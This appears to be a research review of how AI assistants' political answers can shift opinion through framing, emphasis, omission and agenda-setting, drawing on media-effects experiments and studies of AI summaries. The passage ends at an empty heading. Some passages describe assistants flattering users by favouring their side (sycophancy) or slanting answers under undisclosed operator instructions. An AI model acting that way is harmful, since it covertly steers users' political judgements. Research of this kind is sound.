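# Framing and agenda-setting as hidden channels of political influence in AI assistants' answers

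## What framing, emphasis and agenda-setting are, and how an answer can carry them

When an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude answers a political question, it leaves out most of what is relevant. A few paragraphs on immigration or taxes can raise some issues and not others, put one argument first, give another a single sentence, and describe the same policy in more or less favorable words. Scholars of the news media have argued for decades that such choices can influence opinion even when every sentence is true and the writer takes no side. They study these choices as framing, agenda-setting and priming, and the concepts apply equally well to text written by AI.

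### Basic terms

A text's stance is the position it openly takes on a political question, such as "Congress should raise the minimum wage." Slant is a lean toward one political side, which a text can have even if it takes no stance.

Framing "essentially involves selection and salience" (Entman, 1993). A writer selects some aspects of a subject and makes them prominent, which promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. A frame need not do all four things, and one sentence can do several of them.

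Salience means prominence, in a text or in a person's mind. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. But salience also depends on the reader's existing ideas. Entman noted that a single mention in an obscure part of a text can stand out to a reader whose ideas it fits, while the same reader may miss a point the writer stressed heavily. Finding a frame in a text, including an AI answer, therefore does not show that it influenced anyone.

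Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. The first, equivalence framing, gives logically identical information in different words, such as 90% employment and 10% unemployment. Entman retells the best-known case, an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so the expected number of survivors was 200 under both. 72% chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when the same options were described in terms of deaths (400 certain deaths, or a one-third chance of none and a two-thirds chance of 600).

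Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others, so that a reader judges an issue by the ones stressed. Unlike in equivalence framing, the information itself differs between versions. Entman cites 1991 survey research on the rights of people with AIDS, in which a majority of the public supported those rights when the question stressed civil liberties, but supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A person could reasonably care about both considerations. Emphasis framing is harder to condemn than equivalence framing, because drawing attention to a neglected consideration may improve someone's judgement. It is also more common in assistants' answers, since two answers to the same question seldom contain exactly the same information.

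Agenda-setting means changing which issues people think are important by changing how much attention those issues get. Suppose someone asks an assistant what the midterm elections are about, and the answer discusses inflation and crime at length but never mentions climate policy. If the user then thinks inflation and crime matter more than before, the answer has set part of that user's agenda, even if it took no position on either issue. This can lead to priming, which means changing the standards by which people judge politicians or policies by making some issues more prominent. The same user might now judge a senator mainly on inflation.

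The AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville describes the boundary between framing, agenda-setting and priming as contested, and reports the complaint that "framing" is sometimes used too broadly to explain much. For assistants, agenda-setting and emphasis framing differ in practice mostly by level. Agenda-setting is the choice of which issues to raise, and emphasis framing is the choice of which considerations to stress within an issue.

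### How emphasis can reverse an attitude

Psychologists have a simple formula for what emphasis might do, the expectancy-value model of attitudes:

A = Σ (wᵢ × vᵢ)

A is a person's overall attitude toward something, such as a policy. Each vᵢ is the person's evaluation of one consideration, positive or negative, and each wᵢ is that consideration's weight in the judgement. In the simplest version, the weights add up to 1.

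Suppose a person considers two consequences of a higher minimum wage. She values the gain in workers' earnings at +3 and the loss of some jobs at −2. If she gives both equal weight, her attitude is (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × −2) = +0.5, and she mildly favours the increase. She then reads something that dwells on job losses, and the weights shift to 0.3 for earnings and 0.7 for jobs. Her attitude becomes (0.3 × 3) + (0.7 × −2) = −0.5, and she mildly opposes the increase. She still believes that earnings would rise and some jobs would be lost, and she values each consequence as she did before.

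With these values the formula reduces to A = 5w − 2, where w is the weight on earnings, so she favours the increase whenever w is above 0.4. A modest drop in w would turn someone who starts at 0.5 against the increase, but someone who starts at 0.9 would need a very large one. Someone who sees no harm in the job losses values them at zero, and will not come to oppose the policy however much an answer stresses them. Entman made a similar point about the AIDS question, noting that someone with a strong civil liberties philosophy might reject mandatory testing even if the question mentioned only public health.

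Priming follows the same arithmetic, except that the weights apply to issues instead of consequences. A voter who rates a senator +2 on the economy and −3 on immigration has an overall attitude of −0.5 if the two issues have equal weight. If the economy's weight rises to 0.7 and immigration's falls to 0.3, the attitude becomes +0.5.

Ordinary persuasion changes the evaluations instead. An argument that displaced workers quickly find new jobs might move the −2 to −1. The distinction is less clear in practice. Framing researchers usually treat the weight as importance, but in some versions of the model it stands for how likely a person thinks a consequence is, so changing it would change a belief. The formula also fits equivalence framing badly, because the disease programmes have the same consequences under both descriptions and fixed evaluations would predict no change. Researchers also can't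 observe the weights directly and have to infer them from what people report, for example by asking them to rate how important each consideration is.

### Where two accurate answers can differ

Suppose a user asks what would happen if Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The question is neutral. Here are two short answers an assistant could give.

Answer A: *Millions of low-paid workers would earn more. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that a phased rise to $15 would lift about 900,000 people out of poverty. Economists who compared neighbouring counties across state borders found that a higher wage floor raised restaurant workers' earnings with no detectable loss of jobs. Some families could also need less public assistance. Some employers might hire fewer people. Would you like to see how far a minimum-wage income goes toward rent in your state?*

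Answer B: *Employers would face higher labour costs, and some would cut jobs or hours. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that a phased rise to $15 would reduce employment by about 1.4 million. Economists at the University of Washington found that hours in low-wage jobs fell after Seattle mandated a $13 minimum for large employers in 2016. Businesses would also pass some of the cost on to customers. Workers who kept their jobs and hours might earn more. Would you like to see how small businesses have responded to past increases?*

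Neither answer takes a stance, and a fact-checker could pass both. They differ in at least eight ways.

| Channel | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Issues raised | Poverty, public assistance, rent | Business costs, working hours, prices |
| Arguments omitted | Higher prices; the estimate of lost jobs | Lower poverty; savings on public assistance |
| Order | Workers' pay comes first | Employers' costs come first |
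| Space | One statement in five concerns harm | One statement in five concerns benefit |
| Wording | "Wage floor", "lift out of poverty" | "Mandated", "labour costs" |
| Hedging | Pay "would" rise; hiring "might" fall | Some jobs "would" go; pay "might" rise |
| Sources | The budget office's poverty estimate; the county study | The budget office's jobs estimate; the Seattle study |
| Suggested follow-up | Rent | Small businesses |

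The budget office's two estimates come from the same analysis, so even requiring assistants to cite a respected nonpartisan source would not have made these answers alike. Newspapers have no close equivalent to the suggested follow-up questions. A user who accepts one gets a second answer on the same theme, so a small difference in emphasis can grow over a conversation.

If the woman with the +3 and −2 evaluations weighted them by the share of space each answer gave to the two considerations, Answer A would put her at (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × −2) = +2.0 and Answer B at (0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × −2) = −1.0. There is no good reason to expect readers to be so easily influenced, since most already have some view of the minimum wage, and a paragraph may shift their weights slightly or not at all. The calculation shows an extreme case, and only experiments on people can measure the channels' actual effect.

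The two answers differ in information as well as emphasis. A user who had never heard that a higher minimum wage might reduce employment would learn it from Answer B but hardly at all from Answer A. Entman thought omission mattered most in this situation, when people have information about one interpretation and little about the alternatives. An experiment comparing the two answers would measure the combined effect of new facts and changed emphasis, and would need further conditions to separate them.

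### Errors, advocacy and agreement with the user

Other problems with political answers get more public attention. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A reader can find both problems in a single answer, by checking its claims against the record or seeing that it recommends a candidate. To notice an omission or an unusual order, the reader has to compare the answer with another version.

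AI answers can become more accurate and still leave out relevant information. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of common voter questions before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent responses even as the accuracy of AI platforms improved. The questions covered matters such as registration and voting locations, and incomplete answers to them are slanted only if the gaps favour one side.

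Open advocacy seems to be rare in ChatGPT's answers. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 users ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Two LLM graders, meaning language models that score another model's answers, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They also found small partisan differences between answers, which a test for endorsements alone would have missed. The researchers, whose analysis is preliminary, attribute these differences mainly to what the answers emphasised.

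Agreement with the user, which AI researchers call sycophancy, differs from framing, emphasis and agenda-setting because it describes whose views an answer favours, not how the answer favours them. An assistant can flatter a conservative user by openly endorsing the user's opinion or by quietly putting conservative arguments first. A uniform slant would push all users in one direction, while sycophancy would push each user further toward the side they already favour and might leave average opinion unchanged.

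### Training, instructions and personalisation

Slant in an answer can come from how the model was trained, from instructions, or from what the system knows about the user.

Training affects an assistant's default answer, which is the answer it gives to a neutral question when it has no instructions to lean either way. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour, often using people's ratings of its answers. Either stage can make the model tend to mention certain arguments first or prefer certain terms. This slant is latent bias, and a Yale study of AI-written history summaries has tested its effect on readers. Entman wrote that communicators make framing judgements consciously or unconsciously, and a default answer can carry a frame that no developer chose.

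Prompted bias comes from instructions, which may be given by the user ("explain this from a union's point of view"), the developer, or a company that runs a service on somebody else's model. Users of commercial chatbots usually do not see the system-level instructions the operator has added. Kulp (2025) reported in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the researchers found chatbots "sensitive to steering", so such instructions are a practical way to change political answers.

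Personalisation adapts answers to each user. ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, including details the user never asked it to remember. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, models can often access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data even with memory switched off. Two people can therefore type the same question and get answers with different emphases, though neither asked for that.

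These origins can combine in a single answer, and readers can rarely tell from the text alone which ones shaped it. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A developer might correct latent bias with further training, but that would not address an operator's undisclosed instruction.

### Why users do not see the difference

The influence is hidden in the sense that the user sees only one of the possible answers. Someone who receives Answer A has no way to tell from it that prices could have been discussed. A newspaper also chooses what to cover, but all its readers get the same front page, and critics can compare it with a rival's. A traditional page of search results shows several headlines from different outlets. An assistant's answer is usually private and may never appear again in the same form.

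Hidden influence can be unintentional, and users can sometimes uncover it. A user who asks for the strongest case on the other side will probably get one, but people have to suspect that something is missing before they ask about it. Entman argued that most people, on most political matters, are not well informed and mentally active enough to supply what a text leaves out, although he acknowledged work describing conditions that reduce the influence of frames.

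Researchers can generate alternative answers to the same question, which ordinary users do not do. The Princeton team sent each question four times from each account, twice with personalisation on and twice with it off. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between two single answers might be chance. The team therefore compared how much answers differed between the two settings with how much they differed within the same setting.

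Such comparisons still require a baseline, the text or condition against which slant is judged. If Answer A leans left compared with Answer B, B is not necessarily neutral. The baseline could be an encyclopaedia article, a balanced list of arguments or the average of many answers, and the same answer may count as slanted against one but not another. Entman saw the same difficulty in opinion polling. If three ways of framing an issue produce 40%, 50% and 60% approval, finding the public's "real" opinion would require agreement on which frame was the fairest and most complete, which rival politicians are unlikely to reach.

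### How many people ask assistants about politics

Estimates of how many US adults use AI chatbots for 2026 election information range from roughly 8% to 40%. The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, which surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project presents the two together as answers that depend on how the question is asked.

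The difference is probably due partly to the period and subject each question covers. Pew asked whether people were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Many more people will say yes if asked whether they have ever used AI for anything related to elections, or whether they use it for politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, roughly 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally.

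The cut-off for frequency matters as much. When the Pew Research Center asked about news from chatbots in August 2025, 2% of adults said they got it often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share who get news from chatbots is therefore 9% or 25%, depending on whether "rarely" counts. The range is even wider in a Gallup poll from May 2026. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reported that 7% relied on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news and information, while 57% did not use it for news at all. A headline could count the remaining third or so with either group.

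Survey percentages also refer to different groups. The 8% of adults who Pew found use chatbots for election information make up 15% of chatbot users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the detailed results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* also reports 15%, but as the share of registered voters who told the polling firm Change Research in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. This second figure measures intention and excludes adults who are not registered.

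Most of these questions miss AI-written summaries at the top of search results. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, only 4% said they would go first to a chatbot to check news about the midterms, while 37% would start with an internet search. Many of those searches now return an AI summary. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 60% of adults read such summaries, while 13% used chatbots to get news. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported that by December, 77% came across them at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. These shares cover searches of every kind, so they don't measure how many people saw a political summary, but they do suggest that chatbot surveys understate how many people read political text written by AI.

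Among the 427 people in Pew's October survey who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. They make up about 3% of all adults. Asking for a candidate's positions is more common and isn't a request for advice, but the assistant still has to select which positions to list and which to put first.

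## Experiments on news, campaigns and search results

Newspapers and television chose which political issues to present to people long before AI assistants did. Researchers have measured how those choices affect audiences for more than fifty years, first with surveys and later with experiments in which they controlled what people saw.

### Which issues people think important

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They also measured how much attention each issue got from the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts that served the town. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of the Mass Media* (1972), they reported a correlation above 0.96 between voters' priorities and media coverage, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it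 rests on a handful of broad issue categories. It also doesn't establish that coverage shaped voters' priorities, since editors may cover what their readers already care about, and a war or a riot raises both coverage and concern.

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder got round this problem by altering the news. In the experiments behind their book *News That Matters* (1987), local residents came in on several consecutive days to watch what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast, which the researchers had edited. In one early experiment, some viewers saw a daily story on weaknesses in US defences, others saw one on pollution, and a third group saw one on inflation. The defence and pollution groups came to rate their issue as more important than before. The inflation group did not, probably because most of its members already ranked inflation near the top. The experiments also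 showed priming, in which viewers who had seen many stories about a problem gave the president's handling of it more weight when they judged his overall performance. The early experiments had only a few dozen participants each, and people who watch a newscast in a researcher's office probably pay more attention than they would at home.

Testing the same idea on a whole country is much harder. King (2018) explained in lecture slides that researchers can rarely randomise what the media cover and that outlets compete for readers, so it is difficult to separate the effect of coverage from its causes. Researchers have therefore looked for accidents that resemble an experiment, such as a hill that blocks a new television signal from some homes, or the arrival of Fox News in some towns before others.

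In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomised the timing of real news coverage. They persuaded 48 mostly small US news outlets to take part. In each run, a few outlets agreed to publish articles on the same broad policy area, such as immigration, at the same time. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, picked one at random for publication and used the other as the comparison. The outlets kept control of what they published.

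Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 13,166 over the week, which is about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 9% of a normal week's. This is a large response to a few articles from a few outlets, and King and colleagues found similar effects across subgroups of the population. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage changes what people talk about, but weaker evidence about how they rank issues, because people can post about an issue without thinking it important, and those who post about politics on Twitter are unusual.

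### One frame, two frames

The standard example of emphasis framing in the news is coverage of a Ku Klux Klan rally. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed university students one of two local television stories about a rally in Ohio. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, which presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service, produced the same result.

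Nelson and colleagues also tested whether the stories worked by making one idea come to mind more easily or by changing how much it mattered to people. They found no change in how readily participants thought of free speech or public order, but the frames did change how important participants considered public order. This fits the expectancy-value model, in which emphasis shifts the weight people give to each consideration. It also suggests that readers have to judge a consideration important before it affects their opinion, so they do more than repeat what they have just read.

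Wording alone can produce very large differences in survey answers. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004 that 85% of respondents would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question stressed free speech, and 45% would when it stressed public safety. They objected, though, that people rarely hear only one side of a political dispute. Respondents who were given both frames together were more likely to choose the position that matched their own values.

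Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined this competition more closely in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran experiments with adults and college students on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to rally. In the urban growth experiment, participants considered a proposal to limit development around a city. Chong and Druckman had first asked other people which arguments they found convincing, then chose a strong and a weak argument for each side. The strong argument in favour was that the plan would preserve open space, and the strong argument against was that it would raise housing costs. They gave different groups different combinations of the arguments and repeated some of them.

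A strong frame on its own moved opinion, and two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak frame did little to help it against a strong one. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition between frames changed their influence but didn't eliminate it. Counting the arguments on each side of an assistant's answer could therefore be misleading. An answer with three weak points for a policy and one strong point against it may lean against the policy.

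Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects. Overall, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible. By convention, a medium effect is a Cohen's d of about 0.5, and a small one is about 0.2. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average person in one group above about 69% of the other group. A d of 0.2 puts that person above about 58%, where 50% would mean no difference.

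Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect close to zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Voters in these elections usually know each candidate's party and hear from both sides. Someone who asks an assistant about a local ballot measure or an unfamiliar regulation may have no party label to go by and may hear only one side.

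Researchers also dispute whether emphasis is what changes people's opinions in these experiments, since the competing versions usually differ in their facts as well. In a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. A review of framing research by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describes framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. On this view, someone who changes their mind after reading a one-sided answer may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from a poor sample of the facts.

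### What happens when viewers change channel

In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN. They were studying what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which an outlet selects the information that helps its own side. The 763 participants typically watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, as Fortune (2022) reported. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. This group had more than 300 members, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). In the full sample, 92% called themselves Republicans and 90% had voted in 2016, so most researchers would have expected them to resist persuasion.

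Yet watching CNN changed both what they believed and what they thought important. They became about five percentage points more likely to believe that some people suffer from long Covid, and about 11 points less likely to say that the president should put containing violent protesters ahead of dealing with the coronavirus. That month CNN covered the pandemic heavily, while Fox gave more time to protests and disorder. The viewers remained conservative. Because the two channels differed in their choice of topics, facts, guests and tone, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from any one of these.

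PolitiFact reported that the longtime Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month also became more aware that channels set an agenda through their choice of topics. Watching CNN gave them another channel to compare with Fox.

### The order of search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson directly tested the effect of ranking order in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), running five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Most of the American participants used a mock search engine to research two candidates from an Australian election, about whom they knew little. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but the researchers ranked the pages to favour one candidate, the other or neither. They reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic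 groups. The shift was only about 11% in the Indian experiment, the most realistic of the five because it took place during a real election.

These percentages are easy to misread. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), the researchers define the measure as the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side:

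Manipulation power = (number after − number before) / number before

One of their experiments was about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Of the 246 people who saw biased rankings, 124 chose the side their rankings favoured before searching, and 155 did afterwards. The increase of 31 is 25% of 124, so the manipulation power was 25%. But 31 is only 12.6% of the 246 people in the two groups. If 31 people had chosen that side at the start, the same net gain would have given a manipulation power of 100%. Press reports that a search engine can shift "20% of undecided voters", or even 80%, therefore overstate what the experiments found. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticised both figures and the way newspapers repeated them.

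Epstein and Li also had a control group, which saw rankings that alternated between the two sides. Their measure of manipulation power excludes this group, but its average opinions can be compared with those of the other groups on a scale from −5 (strongly anti) to +5 (strongly pro).

| Topic | Ranking | Before | After | Change | Change minus control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Pro first | 1.62 | 1.99 | +0.37 | +0.65 |
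| Artificial intelligence | Anti first | 1.78 | 0.18 | −1.60 | −1.32 |
| Artificial intelligence | Alternating | 1.31 | 1.03 | −0.28 | |
| Fracking | Pro first | −0.79 | −0.09 | +0.70 | +1.43 |
| Fracking | Anti first | −0.68 | −2.44 | −1.76 | −1.03 |
| Fracking | Alternating | −0.24 | −0.97 | −0.73 | |

The control group, which saw alternating results about fracking, still became more opposed to it. After subtracting that change, the pro-fracking ranking had a larger effect than the anti-fracking one, although without the subtraction the anti-fracking ranking looks more than twice as powerful. In the AI experiment, each biased group ended up about 0.3 standard deviations from the control group, closer to a small effect than a medium one.

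The participants were also unusually easy to influence. Epstein and Li recruited them online in 2016, admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic, and measured their opinions again immediately after the search. Participants in the AI group rated their familiarity with each side's arguments at about 3 out of 10. On a third topic, whether people are born gay or choose to be, the manipulation power was 17.8%.

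Epstein's group has replicated its main result several times, and one replication also tested warnings. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues found a shift of 39.0% with biased rankings. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results eliminated it. The experiment suggests that awareness of the bias offers some protection. In the original experiments, the few people who noticed the bias moved even further than the rest, but that is weaker evidence because they had not been assigned at random to notice it.

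In the preregistered study *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Tim Draws and colleagues gave people with mild opinions a balanced set of search results on one of five debated topics and varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward the majority view among the results they examined.

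The two sets of findings are compatible if order matters mostly because it determines what people read. Few users will open all 30 pages in a search experiment, so putting a page near the bottom has much the same effect as leaving it out. But most users will probably read all of a five-sentence answer from an assistant, so the choice of arguments may matter more than their order. Order could become important again in a long answer that users only skim.

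The search experiment closest to an assistant gave people one answer instead of a list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another study from Epstein's institute, tested biased answer boxes at the top of search results and a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. A single spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. Epstein and his co-authors again chose undecided people and unfamiliar Australian candidates, and used the same kind of measure. The answers also favoured a candidate much more plainly than a typical assistant would. The results show that one answer can be enough to sway someone who knows almost nothing about a choice, but they are weak evidence about the effect of subtle differences in emphasis.

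### What strengthens and weakens the effects

Prior opinion limits all of these effects, though not in a simple way. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, found that among moderately informed people and people with weak political values, frames changed both what they believed about the issue and how important they thought each consideration was. Among highly informed people and those with strong values, frames changed only the importance they gave each consideration. The least informed showed no framing effect, perhaps because they did not connect the frame to the policy. These results are compatible with the search experiments, whose participants had up to 15 minutes to read about a subject. People who ask an assistant a political question are also paying attention to it, and often ask because they don't yet know the answer. Many people in news audiences are neither paying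 attention nor looking for an answer, so assistants' users may be more receptive in this respect.

Frames also work better when they come from a source people trust. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman attributed the same framed article about a Klan rally to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Only the *Times* version affected opinions. Hartman and Weber also used a Klan rally in *Who Said What?* (2009). They concluded that it matters whether the source shares the reader's ideology, although their results were mixed when readers saw competing frames.

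An assistant has no declared party, so its users lack a cue that Fox and CNN viewers can use to discount what they hear. Some users will treat it as a neutral expert and others will distrust anything from a technology company, so the net effect could be to increase or reduce its influence. When an assistant cites its sources, readers may judge the cited newspaper or agency and ignore the fact that the assistant selected it.

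The biggest difference between a private answer and the news is exposure to rival frames. A voter who sees one side's advertisement will often see the other side's too. If an assistant's answer leaves out the strongest opposing argument, nobody on the other side knows to reply. This is closer to the one-frame experiments, where the effects were larger. But most people have already heard the main arguments about abortion or immigration many times, and an assistant can put both sides into a single answer more easily than a campaign can.

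The effects usually fade, but researchers disagree about how fast. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of about $2 million of broadcast advertising across different areas. The ads strongly affected voting preferences, but the effects had largely disappeared within a week or so. Chong and Druckman reported in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that when opposing messages arrived days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message held on to their opinions for longer. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found slower decay in *Getting Real* (2011), an experiment with 625 people. Some effects of a news frame were still detectable after two weeks. In Broockman and Kalla's experiment, most of the changes had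 faded two months after the payments stopped, and by then the viewers had largely gone back to Fox.

Participants in most framing experiments read only what the researcher gives them. When political scientists let people choose their own further reading about health care policy over several weeks, the first frame tended to stick and people rejected later ones, much as if the researchers had repeated the first frame several times. An assistant's first answer might persist in the same way if it shapes the user's follow-up questions. Consulting the same assistant every week could also renew a fading effect, as regular viewing does for Fox viewers. Experiments that measured opinion once, a few minutes after a single text, don't establish either possibility.

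## Experiments in which people read AI summaries or write with AI suggestions

Researchers have since run similar experiments with text from language models. In some, people read an AI summary much as they would a news report. In others, they write while an assistant suggests the next words, which has no close equivalent in research on news.

### Four versions of two historical events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary factual summary can change readers' politics. They recruited 1,912 participants, matched to the US population on several characteristics, and gave each short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 led by the Third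 World Liberation Front. The protesters called for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, and the protests led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. The first came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, they told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions and had it write from that point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate.

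After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
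| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event. But the default effect is small. A d of 0.14 means that the average reader of the default summaries gave more liberal answers than about 56% of Wikipedia readers. The difference would be the same if one reader in ten answered a full point more liberally and everyone else's answers stayed the same. Shu and colleagues describe the effect as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. All four averages lie between those two points on the scale, with 3.47 and 3.57 on either side of the halfway mark.

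Even so, the result surprised Daniel Karell, the study's senior author. He told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. His team chose obscure events because people have few fixed opinions about them, and he would have expected no effect for the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot. The experiment therefore tested conditions that favour influence, though these may also be common, since people often ask assistants about things they don't know.

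### How secure the default effect is

When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. A further statistical analysis gave moderate support for an effect of zero in each group. This seems to contradict the overall result. Because the versions were assigned at random, the effects in the three groups should average out to roughly the overall effect, so they can't all be zero if the overall effect is real.

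The most likely explanation is that the groups were too small. An effect that is barely significant in a full sample will usually not be significant in each third of it, even if it is equally large in all three. The liberal summaries moved every group by about 0.2 points, which the researchers could detect, but a shift of 0.1 would have been much harder to detect. Chance may also have inflated the overall figure. The study provides reasonable evidence of a small average effect, but we can't tell from it which readers account for that effect.

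Every participant read something, so the study has no measure of what people would have answered without a summary. The Wikipedia text used as the baseline may have shifted their answers in either direction. If the baseline were instead the midpoint between the liberal and conservative summaries, about 3.52, the default summaries would be 0.05 points to the liberal side and Wikipedia 0.05 points to the conservative side. This midpoint isn't neutral either, but using it halves the apparent slant of the default summaries.

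Because two events are a small sample, the researchers also examined GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. These summaries also tended to have a liberal framing, even when a simpler system message left out the historian role, so the slant is unlikely to have come from an odd choice of events or from the historian instruction. These checks did not measure the summaries' effect on readers. Slant is also hard to separate from accuracy for some of these events, since a plain account of a white mob attacking Black residents may read as liberal.

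*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that what GPT-4o did in 2025 is true of assistants in general. The study had nine models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write summaries and found a widespread tendency toward centrist framing. It had no human readers, and it scored every summary with the same evaluator, so if that evaluator favoured the centre, all nine results would have been affected.

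The experiment also doesn't isolate emphasis, because the Wikipedia and GPT-4o texts may have included different facts about the strike. Style could matter too, since AI prose is often clearer than human prose, and a clearer account of a protest might make readers more sympathetic to it. But style can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also wrote the conservative summaries, which moved readers in the opposite direction.

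Changing wording alone may have little effect. In the first of two preregistered experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms but kept each story's structure. Conservative readers' perceptions of the news did not detectably change. Readers simulated by a language model reacted strongly to the same edits, so a developer who tested wording only on simulated users could find an effect that real people don't show. The experiment measured judgements related to trust, not opinions about policy, and a single null result can't rule out small effects. Still, the result suggests that replacing "mandated" with "required" in an answer about the minimum wage would matter less than adding a missing argument.

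Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) quotes Karell as saying that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The effects could instead fade within days, as many effects of news and advertising do. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of AI summaries like these compound or fade.

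### Latent and prompted bias compared

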